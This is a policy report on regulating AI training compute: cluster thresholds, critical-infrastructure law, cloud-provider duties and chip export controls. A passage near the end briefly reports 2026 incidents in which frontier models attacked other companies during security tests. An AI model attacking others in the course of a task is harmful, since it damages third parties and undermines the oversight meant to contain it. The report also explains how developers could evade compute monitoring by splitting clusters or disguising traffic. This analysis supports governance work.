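The number of chips a cluster needs depends on the chip and on how one counts operations. Chips are faster when they work with less precise numbers, which take up fewer bits. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip when these texts were written, can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice that on 8-bit numbers, without sparsity. So:

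- in 16-bit arithmetic, 10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000 chips
- in 8-bit arithmetic, 10^20 ÷ (2 × 10^15) = 50,000 chips

None of the three texts specifies the number of bits. "Theoretical maximum" suggests the fastest arithmetic that the chip can use for training, and developers do train in 8-bit, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did for its V3 model in 2024. The lower figure is therefore safer for a company that wants to comply. The number is lower still with newer chips. Nvidia's B200 performs about 4.5 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit, so about 22,000 of them would reach the threshold.

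The cluster and model thresholds fit together fairly well. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example, which reached 10^26 operations in about 29 days, has a maximum speed of exactly 10^20 operations per second, the cluster threshold. But a developer willing to wait longer can train a frontier model on a smaller cluster. A cluster of 40,000 H100s is below the threshold even in 8-bit, and a 16-bit training run on it at the same efficiency would take about 72 days. A rule on developers would cover this run but a rule on clusters would not, which is a good reason to have both.

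### Splitting a cluster and slowing its links

Suppose a company has 120,000 H100s. In 16-bit arithmetic their maximum is 1.2 × 10^20, and each half has 6 × 10^19. Links within each half run at 400 gigabits per second. The arrangement of the halves then decides whether there is a large cluster:

| Arrangement | Executive order | SB 1047 | Commerce proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hall, all links at 400 gigabits per second | Yes | Yes | Yes |
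| Two halls in one data centre, 200 between them | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two data centres, 400 between them | No | Probably | Probably |
| Two data centres, 90 between them | No | No | No |

The third row is marked "probably" because SB 1047 and the Commerce proposal refer to "data center networking", which a company could argue means cables inside a data centre, not a long-distance line. That argument is weak, because both omit the order's condition about a single data centre, and such a narrow reading would restore much of it.

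Commerce probably raised the link speed to exclude ordinary commercial data centres, whose networks had been getting faster. But as the second row shows, the higher figure also lets a company split a training cluster into parts joined by a link that is still quite fast.

How much a slow link delays training depends on how often the two halves of the cluster exchange updates. If each weight's update takes 16 bits, a model with a trillion weights has about 16,000 gigabits to exchange. Sending that over a single link would take about three minutes at 90 gigabits per second, or 40 seconds at 400. At the slower speed, exchanging updates after every training step would make the run impractically slow, but pausing once an hour to do so would take only about 5% of the time. Harned suggests that Google's DiPaCo, a method designed for training across poorly connected machines, might let developers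 avoid cluster rules. It is less certain whether such methods produce equally good models at the largest scale, so a developer might lose more than 5% in quality.

It is also unclear whether the speed limit applies to each link or to all links combined. Ten links of 90 gigabits per second can together carry 900, though none exceeds the limit of 100. A regulator would surely want to count the total, but none of the three texts clearly allows this.

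If operations are counted in 8-bit, however, each half of the example has a maximum of 1.2 × 10^20 and qualifies alone, so every entry in the table becomes "yes". To avoid qualifying, the company would have to divide its chips into at least three groups, each slowly connected to the others or, under the executive order, in a separate data centre. A legislature could make splitting much harder just by specifying the number of bits.

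If two companies each own half the chips in a single hall, the order's duty on those who "possess" a cluster does not clearly apply to either. SB 1047 handles split ownership better, because it doesn't matter who owns the chips if one company operates them all. If each company operates its own half, a regulator could still try to treat them as one operator, because the bill's definition of "person" includes joint ventures and groups acting in concert.

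### Federal land and the bills of 2026

The government can also attach conditions to a site when it owns the land. In January 2025, days before leaving office, President Biden signed an order opening federal sites to AI data centres. In *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership*, Biden (2025) said that agencies would impose "key requirements and safeguards" on developers at those sites. One advantage over ordinary regulation is that the government can write the duties into the lease without defining an affiliate or a cluster. But the duties bind only companies that want federal land. President Trump revoked the order that July and issued another, the Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, to speed up data centre construction.

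Members of Congress introduced several relevant bills in 2026, most of them about either models or buildings:

- S. 4214, the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), is a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would stop construction until further legislation follows.
- H.R. 8488 would require developers of "AI-focused data centers" to disclose certain information before they build. FastDemocracy's *HR 8488* (2026), a bill-tracking page, shows it going to a House committee in April.
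- S. 5054 combines public disclosure by data centres with limits on their tax breaks, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, a law firm's summary. The firm also describes another bill under which a federal agency would keep a public register of frontier *models*.
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules, as MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports.

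The last of these comes closest to a licensing scheme. The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* describes a new department that would license AI labs and authorise their advanced work. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*, says that 10^25 operations would trigger the pause and that both the House and Senate versions are in committee. In these accounts, the licence would go to the lab, not to the owner or operator of its computers.

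None of these bills, as described, sets up a register or licence specifically for training clusters. H.R. 8488 comes closest to a register of facilities, since officials would at least learn about a site before it was built. Some academics support registering or licensing training clusters, but in 2026 the politics of data centres was mostly about electricity and noise. Landes reports that American communities voted on roughly 45 data-centre measures in November and passed about 33 restrictive ones, mainly because of concerns about utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

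### Critical-infrastructure law

Some governments already regulate data centres because hospitals, banks and public services depend on them. These laws aim to keep data centres running and protect them from cyberattacks. A company could comply fully while training a very dangerous model, provided the data centre was secure and had reliable backup power. But the laws do help protect model weights, and they often apply directly to the data centre's owner or operator. They differ most in how they treat data centres that a company runs for its own use, which several large developers use to train their models.

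| | Data centre that serves other companies | Data centre for the owner's own use |
|---|---|---|
| EU: NIS2 Directive | Regulated if the provider is medium-sized or larger | Not a regulated service in itself |
| UK: Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced | Regulated from 1 megawatt | Regulated from 10 megawatts |
| Australia: Security of Critical Infrastructure Act | Regulated if it serves government or holds important data for a critical asset | Regulated if it forms part of a critical asset |

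The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022, which member states implement through national laws, covers providers of cloud and data-centre services. Its preamble excludes in-house corporate data centres "owned and operated by the entity concerned, for its own purposes". A developer that owns and runs a cluster in France for its own use would therefore not be a data-centre provider.

The exclusion refers to the entity, not the corporate group, and NIS2 defines an entity as a single legal or natural person. If a subsidiary owns the data centre and runs it for its parent, the subsidiary is arguably not acting for its own purposes, so it provides a data-centre service. On this reading, putting the computers into a separate company would bring them under the law. The group could reply that a service needs outside customers, and national regulators may not all agree. A joint venture that leases out a building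 with power and cooling has a weaker claim to the exclusion, because its tenant is a different company.

NIS2 can also cover an in-house cluster because of the other services a company provides. The directive regulates cloud providers, search engines and social networks, and a regulated company must protect all the network and information systems it uses for its operations. Meta and Google would therefore have duties for a European cluster even if running it did not count as a data-centre service. A lab that only trained models might have no such duties.

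The duties are more concrete than those in the frontier laws. A data-centre provider must manage risks to its systems and their "physical environment". It must give authorities an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident and a fuller notice within 72 hours, and it must tell its customers where appropriate. Theft of a tenant's weights would probably count as significant, because an incident qualifies if it can cause considerable damage to another person or company, even if nobody is injured. A landlord whose guard finds a forced cabinet therefore has its own duty to report if the incident is significant.

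National authorities can inspect sites under NIS2, but the Commission apparently cannot do so under the AI Act. A cybersecurity inspector can enter a French data centre but has no mandate to examine what the model there can do, while the AI Office can test the model but has to rely on others to check the site's physical security. Sharing information between them would be an obvious improvement.

NIS2 also expressly counts the parent company's turnover when capping fines, a point Article 101 of the AI Act leaves open. For the most important entities, which include large data-centre providers, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of the worldwide turnover of "the undertaking to which the essential entity belongs", whichever is higher.

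The UK government introduced its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025. As introduced, the bill would regulate data centres with a "rated IT load" (the electrical power available to their computing equipment) of at least 1 megawatt. The threshold would be 10 megawatts for an enterprise data centre, which a company runs solely for its own business.

Both thresholds are far below the power a frontier training cluster needs. Nvidia gives a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 10 megawatts supports about 7,800 chips, and the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples would need about 128 megawatts. A company might dispute whether a subsidiary that serves only its parent is running an enterprise data centre, but a cluster of this size would exceed the threshold either way. The British test is therefore harder to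 avoid by reorganising a company than the European one. It is also far simpler to check than a threshold of 10^20 operations per second, because the capacity of an electricity connection doesn't depend on how many bits the chips use for each number.

The bill's duties resembled those of NIS2, with a first notice of a serious incident due within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72. It also required data-centre operators to notify customers likely to be affected by an incident. For a developer that rents its compute, this notice could be the most valuable part, because the developer's own reporting deadlines generally start when it learns of the problem.

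**Australia.** The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act regulates listed kinds of asset, such as electricity networks, ports and banks. Parliament amended it in late 2024, after large data breaches in which intruders took customer records from systems outside the regulated asset. A data storage system now counts as part of a critical asset if it meets four conditions:

1. The company responsible for the asset owns or operates the system.
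2. The company uses it, or will use it, in connection with the asset.
3. It stores or processes "business critical data", which includes large sets of personal records and the information needed to run the asset.
4. There is a material risk that a hazard affecting the system could also affect the asset.

This applies environmental law's ancillary-facility approach to computers. The fourth condition serves much the same purpose as the pollution condition in the Industrial Emissions Directive. No condition requires proximity, so an electricity company's records can be part of its network even if they are in another city.

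The amendments currently do little for AI safety because the Act does not list frontier models or their developers as a kind of critical asset. A cluster that a lab runs for itself is therefore not part of any regulated asset. The Act separately covers commercial data-storage and processing providers that serve government or handle business critical data for another critical asset, so a cloud company could come under it for reasons unrelated to the models it hosts.

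If Parliament added frontier models to the list, the storage that holds their weights would probably meet the last three conditions easily. It would meet the first only if the developer itself owned or operated the storage, in which case the developer would have to protect it as part of the model. Storage that a sister company both owned and ran would not become part of the developer's asset. A drafter could fix this by adding the words "or a related company", although storage at an unrelated cloud provider would still need its own rule.

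## What changes when the developer rents its compute?

An unrelated cloud provider fits awkwardly into a safety law because it and the developer each control part of the same machines. The contract decides which part. Three kinds of contract are common:

- In a *managed cloud*, the provider owns the machines and runs its own software on them, in a layer called a hypervisor that sits underneath whatever the customer installs.
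- In a *bare-metal* rental, the customer gets whole machines without that layer and looks after all the software. The provider still owns the machines and runs the network between them.
- In *colocation*, the customer brings its own machines and rents space, power and cooling for them in someone else's building.

In the table, "host" means the cloud provider or the building's operator. The table combines Heim and colleagues' account of managed and bare-metal rental with the usual terms of colocation.

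| | Managed cloud | Bare metal | Colocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who guards the building | Host | Host | Host, though the customer may lock its own racks |
| Who secures the software | Host underneath, customer above | Customer, except for the network | Customer |
| What the host can see | Machine-hours, power, network traffic, often how busy each chip is | Machine-hours, power, network traffic | Power, and outside traffic if it supplies the connection |
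| How the host can stop the work | Suspend the account or a single machine | Take back the machines or cut the network | Cut the power or the connection |
| Which incidents the host may notice first | Break-ins and attacks on its own software | Break-ins and odd network traffic | Break-ins |

The less control a host has, the less selectively it can stop a workload. A colocation operator that cuts the power stops everything in the customer's racks, including services unrelated to the dangerous model, and may breach its contract. At a leaseback site such as Hyperion, where Meta manages the campus, the landlord can do little more than enforce the lease.

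Renting compute makes incidents harder to report because the developer and the cloud provider may each hold only part of the evidence. In a managed cloud, the provider might see an unfamiliar login to its hypervisor while the developer sees an unexplained copy of its weights. Each might not recognise a theft from its own evidence. A contract that requires them to tell each other promptly about suspicious activity would help more than a shorter legal reporting deadline for the developer.

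### Four jobs for a cloud provider

Heim and colleagues want the law to make use of the provider's position, much as it makes airlines check passengers' identities and refuse boarding to some of them. They propose four roles:

- *Securing*: protecting the weights, training data and other secrets on the provider's machines.
- *Record keeping*: storing basic information about who used how much computing, so that officials can consult it after an incident.
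- *Verifying*: checking who the customer is and whether its use matches what it has told the regulator.
- *Enforcing*: slowing, limiting or cutting off a customer that breaks the rules.

Record keeping is the easiest, because providers already keep most of these records for billing. It also doesn't require routine reporting, since a provider could hold the records and hand them over only when it suspected a violation or received a lawful request.

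Renting compute makes security harder. The authors think a careful provider and a careful customer can together stop most opportunistic attackers, but their defences are "almost certainly inadequate" against state-backed hackers. They therefore want higher security standards for providers whose machines can train frontier models. The customer would still have to protect its own accounts and train its staff, since an attacker could use an engineer's weak password to get around the provider's defences.

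Providers can already enforce rules against an account, and do so when customers don't pay. They can't easily enforce rules against a particular model, because they would have to look at the customer's code or data to know which model was running. When the paper appeared in 2024, American law also gave them little authority to act for the government. According to the paper, federal emergency powers covered foreign customers, while the Defense Production Act could be used to demand information but not to set up a continuing system of checks. California's SB 1047 would have given cluster operators some of these duties, including the duty to have a shutdown capability.

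Providers also have a commercial reason not to cut off a developer. SpaceX would presumably lose $1.25 billion in rent if it cut off Anthropic at Memphis for a month. A provider facing such a loss needs a clear legal order to act on, and probably protection from being sued for obeying it.

### What the bill reveals

A provider can learn a good deal about a workload without opening the customer's files. Heim and colleagues distinguish between compute accounting, which measures how much computing the customer used, and workload classification, which assesses what kind of work it was.

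The simplest estimate of how much computation a customer used comes from the bill. Suppose a customer rents 50,000 chips for 60 days, and each can perform 10^15 operations per second. At full speed, they would perform about 2.6 × 10^26 operations. At the 40% efficiency assumed in earlier examples, the total is about 1.04 × 10^26, just above the threshold in the state frontier laws. If the provider also measures how busy the chips were and finds that they averaged 25%, the total falls to about 6.5 × 10^25, and the customer cannot have crossed the threshold on those machines.

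The bill gives only an upper limit on the compute used to train any one model, because developers also run many experiments. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) estimates that a project may use two to four times as much compute as its actual training run. In the example, the customer's 1.04 × 10^26 operations might therefore include a training run of 2.6 × 10^25 to 5.2 × 10^25 operations. The provider would have good reason to ask questions but no proof that the customer had trained a frontier model.

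The provider can look at how the machines behave to identify the kind of work they are doing. Heim and colleagues expected a large training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little traffic outside. A model answering users would normally exchange more data with the internet. The six commercial providers they interviewed said they often collected such information already to improve their services.

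Researchers have tested the idea on a smaller scale. Classifiers trained on records from more than 3,000 workloads in an MIT dataset were 95% accurate at telling AI workloads apart across ten model designs. Other studies of high-performance computing got similar results, some using only power data. This is encouraging even for colocation, where the host may see little besides power use.

But a classifier that is right 95% of the time would raise mostly false alarms if few workloads were frontier training runs. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large workloads, ten of them frontier training runs, and its classifier is 95% accurate on both kinds. It would catch nine or ten of the real runs and wrongly flag about 50 others. Heim and colleagues accept that a 5% error rate may be too high if every alarm goes to a regulator. They also warn that real customers' workloads would be more varied than the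 test workloads, which the researchers mostly ran themselves on a few kinds of hardware.

One proposal is to combine the classifier with a declaration. The customer states what it intends to do, the provider checks this against the machines' behaviour, and a person investigates any mismatch. A customer could disguise a training run by changing its traffic or leaving chips partly idle, but this would waste computing power on a project that already costs tens of millions of dollars. The added expense is a reasonable deterrent for a commercial lab, but a government that wanted a secret model might accept it.

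Billing and hardware data don't show which training data the customer used or whether it ran a particular safety test. Confidential computing might eventually let a customer prove these things without revealing anything else, but in 2024 nobody had fully validated this in commercial use.

### Knowing the customer

All of this is more useful if the provider knows who the customer is. Egan and Heim propose a scheme modeled on the know-your-customer rules in banking, under which banks must establish who owns an account and report suspicious activity. They would apply it only to customers using about as much computing as the leading models of 2023 needed, and would review that threshold regularly.

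Above the threshold, the provider would collect the customer's proof of incorporation, registered address and directors' names. It would also identify the customer's beneficial owners, defined here as any individual who exercises substantial control over the company or owns at least 25% of it. The provider would then check these details against government registers and ask in general terms what the computing was for. If the customer was a "sublessor", renting the capacity on to someone else, the provider would investigate that arrangement too.

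Because the total builds up during a contract, Egan and Heim suggest warnings at points such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. If a customer reached the threshold without passing the checks, the provider would cut off access. They expect few surprises, since a customer that wants thousands of chips normally has to negotiate with a sales team first.

The banking precedent also shows how reporting rules can fail. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reports rose sharply. Customers then became more evasive, breaking large sums into smaller ones to avoid the reports banks had to file on cash transactions above $10,000 in a day. This practice, called structuring, is now a crime in itself.

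Shell companies are another weakness. Egan and Heim hoped that a US rule due to start in January 2024, which required companies to disclose their beneficial owners to the Treasury, would make ownership easier to check. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so a provider now has less information for checking who owns a Delaware company.

### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

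In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their *foreign* customers. Providers would also have had to report any whose transactions could allow them to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity.

The identity checks had no computing threshold. Before opening an account for any foreign customer, a provider would collect the customer's name, address, means of payment and contact details, and the names of its beneficial owners. It would also record the IP addresses the customer logged in from, and keep all these records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. The provider's written programme would have to explain when it would refuse or close an account because it could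 not establish who was behind the account.

The reporting duty depended on the model, but the proposal left the Secretary of Commerce to set the technical conditions later. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the definition could cover every sufficiently large model. This is probably right, since any very capable general model can help somewhat with hacking.

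Corporate structure would have affected the result in several ways:

- *A foreign company's American subsidiary.* A Delaware company counts as a US person. But the exemption for American accounts applies only if all the beneficial owners are American too, so the provider would still have to verify a foreign owner.
- *A customer with many owners.* The proposal uses the same 25% test as Egan and Heim. If five foreign investors each held 20%, none would count through shareholding alone. One might still have "substantial control", a term on which Commerce asked for comments.
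- *An American provider's foreign subsidiary.* Commerce proposed to exclude these subsidiaries from the definition of a US provider, as commenters had asked. An Irish subsidiary renting out its own machines would therefore have no direct duties, although a foreign *branch* of the American company would.
- *Resellers.* American resellers would count as providers. A foreign reseller would have to run its own identity programme, and the American company supplying it would have to make sure that it did. The Irish subsidiary would fall into this category if it resold its parent's capacity.

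Whether the rule applies also depends on the type of contract. The proposal expressly covers bare-metal servers, but the Department of Commerce describes the covered services as ones where the customer does not manage or control the underlying hardware. A colocation customer manages and controls its own hardware, so the operator of the building would probably have no obligations under the rule, even if a foreign developer filled the building with its own chips.

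BIS, the Commerce bureau responsible for the proposal, accepted comments until 29 April 2024. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a text collected in March 2025, still listed it as a proposal, and Commerce does not appear to have finalized it since.

The identity checks come from an order that President Trump signed in January 2021. The training reports and the duties concerning foreign resellers come from President Biden's 2023 order, which has been revoked. Commerce could plausibly revive the identity checks, but would need a new instruction or some other authority for the rest. Export controls deal with foreign customers separately, most recently in a November 2026 rule on remote access.

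Even if adopted in full, the proposal would have done little about domestic risk. SpaceX would have had to verify Anthropic's identity at Colossus only if Anthropic had a foreign beneficial owner. Egan and Heim wanted checks on American developers as well, which makes more sense for safety because a model trained by an American company can be just as dangerous.

### When the developer is its own provider

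The four roles work best when the provider is independent of the developer, which it often isn't. Heim and colleagues cite OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon as examples of close financial ties, and acknowledge that both partners in such a relationship have strong incentives to collude on false reports.

The scheme also covers in-house computing, but that doesn't make the checks reliable there. A subsidiary that runs its parent's data centre can keep good records of chip-hours, but it can hardly refuse service to the people who appoint its managers.

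For these cases, the paper suggests rewards or protection for whistleblowers, direct inspections, and rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers. It also raises the possibility of licensing providers, and compares the problem to the one bank regulators face when an ordinary company owns a bank. Egan and Heim add that the government would probably need new legal authority to cover in-house computing at all.

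Inspection looks the most useful of these. An inspector could compare the chip-hour records with the site's electricity use, which a power company measures independently. Power use doesn't rise in exact proportion to computing, so the comparison wouldn't reveal small errors, but it should reveal a hidden training run of several weeks. Forcing developers to separate from their data centres would be a much bigger intervention and hard to justify for record keeping alone.

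A compute provider's financial interests can also conflict with the developer's. SpaceX competes with Anthropic while renting machines to it. Apart from the rent, SpaceX has no obvious reason to hide Anthropic's violations, but it might be too interested in how Anthropic trains its models.

### Splitting the job and reselling the capacity

A developer can still avoid providers' checks by splitting a training run among several independent providers. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations and a developer plans a run of 1.2 × 10^26. It could perform half the run at one provider, then copy the partly trained weights to another and finish there. Each provider would see 6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the 50% warning level that Egan and Heim suggest but below 80%. With three providers at 4 × 10^25 each, none would reach the 50% level.

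Heim and colleagues reply that a new generation of models typically needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If regulators set the threshold just above existing models, a developer would have to split its next run among more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each one, and few companies can supply clusters of the right size. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, this is convincing for a run of 10^27, but a run of 1.2 × 10^26 could be split between just two providers. The difficulty of finding enough providers therefore constrains the leading labs more than a developer that is slightly behind them and only just above the threshold.

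The other suggestion, that providers record the rate of computing as well as the total, deals with this better. A customer using 50,000 chips at 40% efficiency performs 2 × 10^19 operations per second and would reach 10^26 operations in about 58 days. If the customer leaves after 30 days, the provider knows that it had a cluster big enough for a frontier run and stopped about halfway. It is worth asking the customer why, though there may be an innocent explanation.

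Providers could also share information about their customers, although competition law may restrict this between rivals. Egan and Heim note that American competition authorities have accepted well-designed sharing of information about cyber threats, and they want similar guidance for computing. They also mention private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest. Providers could use it to find a developer that rents from both under its own name, but they would miss one that uses a different shell company for each unless they also compared beneficial owners.

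Resale hides the customer in a different way. A reseller that rents 60,000 chips might be serving 600 small firms or a single developer, and the bill would look the same in both cases, though the network traffic would differ. If all 60,000 chips constantly exchange data, they are probably working on one job. The original provider can often see this even on bare metal, because it still runs the network. It could then require the reseller to identify the customer, if their contract allows it.

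### Confidentiality

Cloud companies promise not to look at their customers' data, and many customers would leave if they broke that promise. Heim and colleagues therefore reject direct access to code and data. They propose using mostly records that providers already hold, and the customers concerned are a few large companies, so the threat to individual privacy is modest.

Trade secrets are a more serious concern. The pattern of traffic between chips can partly reveal how a developer has divided up its model, and the length and size of a training run are also commercially sensitive. A promise to report only suspected violations keeps this information from the government but not from the provider, which at Colossus is a competitor of the developer.

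Confidential computing, which the EU's Code of Practice encourages, can worsen the conflict, because the better it works, the less the provider can verify. It would not hide chip-hours or power use, so the provider could still estimate how much computing a customer used. Heim and colleagues suggest that the customer might send proof of anything more detailed directly to the regulator. That seems better when the provider is also a rival, but it depends on technology that was still in development when they wrote.

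### Who answers for a test that gets out?

The developer and the operator can also be different companies during safety testing. Some of the 2026 incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models attacked other companies involved test environments run with Irregular, a security contractor. A third company, a cloud provider, may supply the machines for such a test.

Responsibility should depend on who could make the decisions that mattered. The developer chooses the model and which of its safeguards to switch off. If a contractor sets the limits on what the model can reach over the network, and also watches the test and can stop it, the contractor is the operator of the test in any ordinary sense and should answer for a badly configured network. If the model is capable of attacking other companies, the developer should still answer for handing it over without first checking those limits,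 because it could have made that check a condition of the contract.

The frontier laws put nearly all of this on the developer. A contractor that only tests a model has no duty to report under the California, New York and Illinois laws, because it didn't train the model. The developer may not have to report either, because an intrusion that injures nobody could easily fall outside the definition of a critical safety incident. Article 91 of the EU AI Act doesn't let the Commission demand logs from a contractor or a cloud company. Ordinary negligence and computer misuse laws might apply to the contractor, but only after someone had suffered harm.

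A developer can fill some of these gaps by contract. It can require the contractor to report any unexpected connection at once, keep its logs and let the developer stop the test remotely. The cloud provider could help too, because it often meters the data that enters and leaves its machines. But it cannot know that an environment should be sealed unless the customer tells it. If the customer did so in advance, the provider could raise an alarm at any outgoing traffic.

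## How do export controls look through subsidiaries and rented computing?

American export controls on AI chips protect national security and impose no model-safety duties, so a company can comply with all of them while training a dangerous model in the United States. They matter here because they look through both ownership and rental, which the frontier laws mostly fail to do. Whether a chip needs a licence can depend on the customer's ultimate parent company and, since November 2026, on who uses the chip remotely.

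BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that proposed the cluster reports, runs these controls under the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations cover exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The strictest chip controls concern Macau and Country Group D:5, a list of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Below, a *restricted company* is one that is headquartered in any of these places or whose ultimate parent is.

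### The headquarters and ultimate-parent test

The first controls on advanced AI chips, in October 2022, depended mainly on where the chips were going, so a Chinese company could try to buy them through a subsidiary in another country. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023, required a licence for advanced chips destined for restricted companies, wherever they operate.

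Suppose a company in Shenzhen owns a holding company in the Cayman Islands, which owns a data-centre company in Singapore. The Singapore company is restricted because its ultimate parent is in Shenzhen, and it would still be restricted if there were more companies in between. An exporter only has to identify the ultimate parent, not map the whole group.

The test is weaker when no owner clearly controls the company. If five Chinese investors each own 20% of the Singapore company and none can direct it, the company is arguably its own ultimate parent, headquartered in Singapore. A company can also move its headquarters, although an exporter would have reason to doubt a move that left all the managers in Shenzhen.

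### Counting a whole group's chips

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to send advanced chips to almost any country, with exceptions for close allies and small orders.

The rule also created two authorisations for trusted data-centre operators, one for building around the world and one for building in particular countries. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), BIS designed them to account for cases where one company owns a data centre while others guard it, own the chips, secure the software or use the computing power.

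American and allied companies with the worldwide authorisation could put at most 25% of their AI computing power outside a list of allied and partner countries. According to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a trade-law website, this share was based on chips "owned by the entity and all its subsidiary and parent entities", so a company could not avoid the limit by moving chips to a subsidiary or parent. For example, if a cloud company owned 60,000 chips in the United States and its subsidiary owned 20,000 of the same model in Brazil, the group would have 25% of its computing power outside the listed countries, the most allowed.

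Counting the chips of parents and subsidiaries together could also help a group meet the limit. The Brazilian subsidiary had all its own chips outside the listed countries, and it met the limit only because its parent owned three times as many at home. The wording also had gaps, since it mentioned parents and subsidiaries but not sister companies. It counted only chips the group owned, so chips rented from an unrelated company would not have counted.

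Companies never had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, because BIS announced in May 2025, shortly before compliance was due, that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed most of it in November 2026. Between those dates, companies were unsure whether the 2023 test still applied, because the Diffusion Rule had moved it to a different section of the regulations. BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance dated 31 May that the test predated the Diffusion Rule and remained in force. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) notes that the test covers subsidiaries operating outside the restricted countries.

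### Remote users in the January 2026 rule

In January 2026, BIS began reviewing license applications to sell some chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 is within both limits, but its newer B200 is not.

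If the chips will be part of a cloud service, the exporter must tell BIS in its application who the intended remote users in certain countries are, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Chinese buyer must also vet its own customers, using what the Federal Register text calls "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures, to prevent unauthorised remote access.

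Two of the conditions resemble the duties on model weights in the frontier laws. According to the law firm Fenwick, the exporter must verify that neither the recipient nor any cloud user will transfer weights trained on the chips to end users not already disclosed to BIS. Any cloud provider must also have physical security where the chips are. But these are conditions of a licence to sell to China, meant to keep models from prohibited users such as foreign militaries. They do not require a developer in California to secure its own servers there.

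### The Affiliates Rule

BIS also keeps lists of particular companies that need licences for a much wider range of American goods. The best known is the Entity List. Until September 2025, a listing covered only the company named, so a listed company could set up an unlisted subsidiary and buy through it.

The Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by one or more listed companies. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) says this matched the 50% test the US Treasury uses for financial sanctions. The rule covered two BIS lists and some companies under Treasury sanctions.

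The stakes of different listed companies count together. If one listed company owns 30% of a cloud provider and another owns 20%, the provider is covered, even if the two owners never vote together. If the second owned 19%, the provider would not be covered. Under the Treasury's method, if a listed company owns half of a holding company that owns half of a data centre, the restrictions also cover the data centre, even though the listed company's economic share of it is only 25%.

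This percentage test does not cover control without ownership. Suppose a foreign venture had the same structure as Hyperion, with a listed company in Meta's position. The listed company would manage and occupy the whole campus, but its 20% stake would not trigger the rule. A listed investment fund that held the other 80% would trigger it, even if its staff had never visited the site. The test's advantage is that exporters can check a shareholding much more easily than a management contract.

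BIS (2025) suspended the rule in November 2025, about six weeks after it took effect, following trade talks with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026 unless BIS extended it. While the rule is suspended, the headquarters and ultimate-parent test still applies, but only to advanced chips and related items. A Singapore subsidiary of a listed Chinese company still needs a licence for H100s because of its parent, but it may be able to buy ordinary American network equipment without one.

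### What the November 2026 rule requires

The 2023 test clearly stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips through subsidiaries abroad, but it was much less clear that it stopped them from renting the chips. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026), by lawyers who write a blog on export controls, reports that as a result, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and data centres there sold computing power to customers in China.

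BIS responded with an interim final rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which took effect on 19 November 2026. An interim final rule binds companies before the agency has considered public comments, which are due here by 19 January 2027. Under the new section 744.24 of the regulations, a company needs a licence if all of the following are true:

1. It exports, reexports or transfers advanced AI chips, servers that contain them, or certain related software and technology.
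2. It has "knowledge" that they are destined for a data centre outside the United States.
3. That data centre provides, or will provide, access to more than 12 million *aggregate TPP*, the sum of the TPP of many chips.
4. The access is "to or for" restricted companies.

BIS will decide applications case by case. The main exemption covers computing power used only for a "commercial recommender system", such as an online shop's tool for ranking products, and requires a report to BIS. A system that generates new content doesn't qualify, so the shop could not use the exemption for a model that writes product descriptions.

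### How many chips is 12 million TPP?

A chip's TPP is its maximum speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers:

- in 16-bit arithmetic, 989.5 × 16 = 15,832
- in 8-bit arithmetic, 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The answer is the same whichever arithmetic is used, because halving the number of bits doubles the speed. This avoids the ambiguity in the 10^20 cluster threshold, where the number of H100s depended on that choice.

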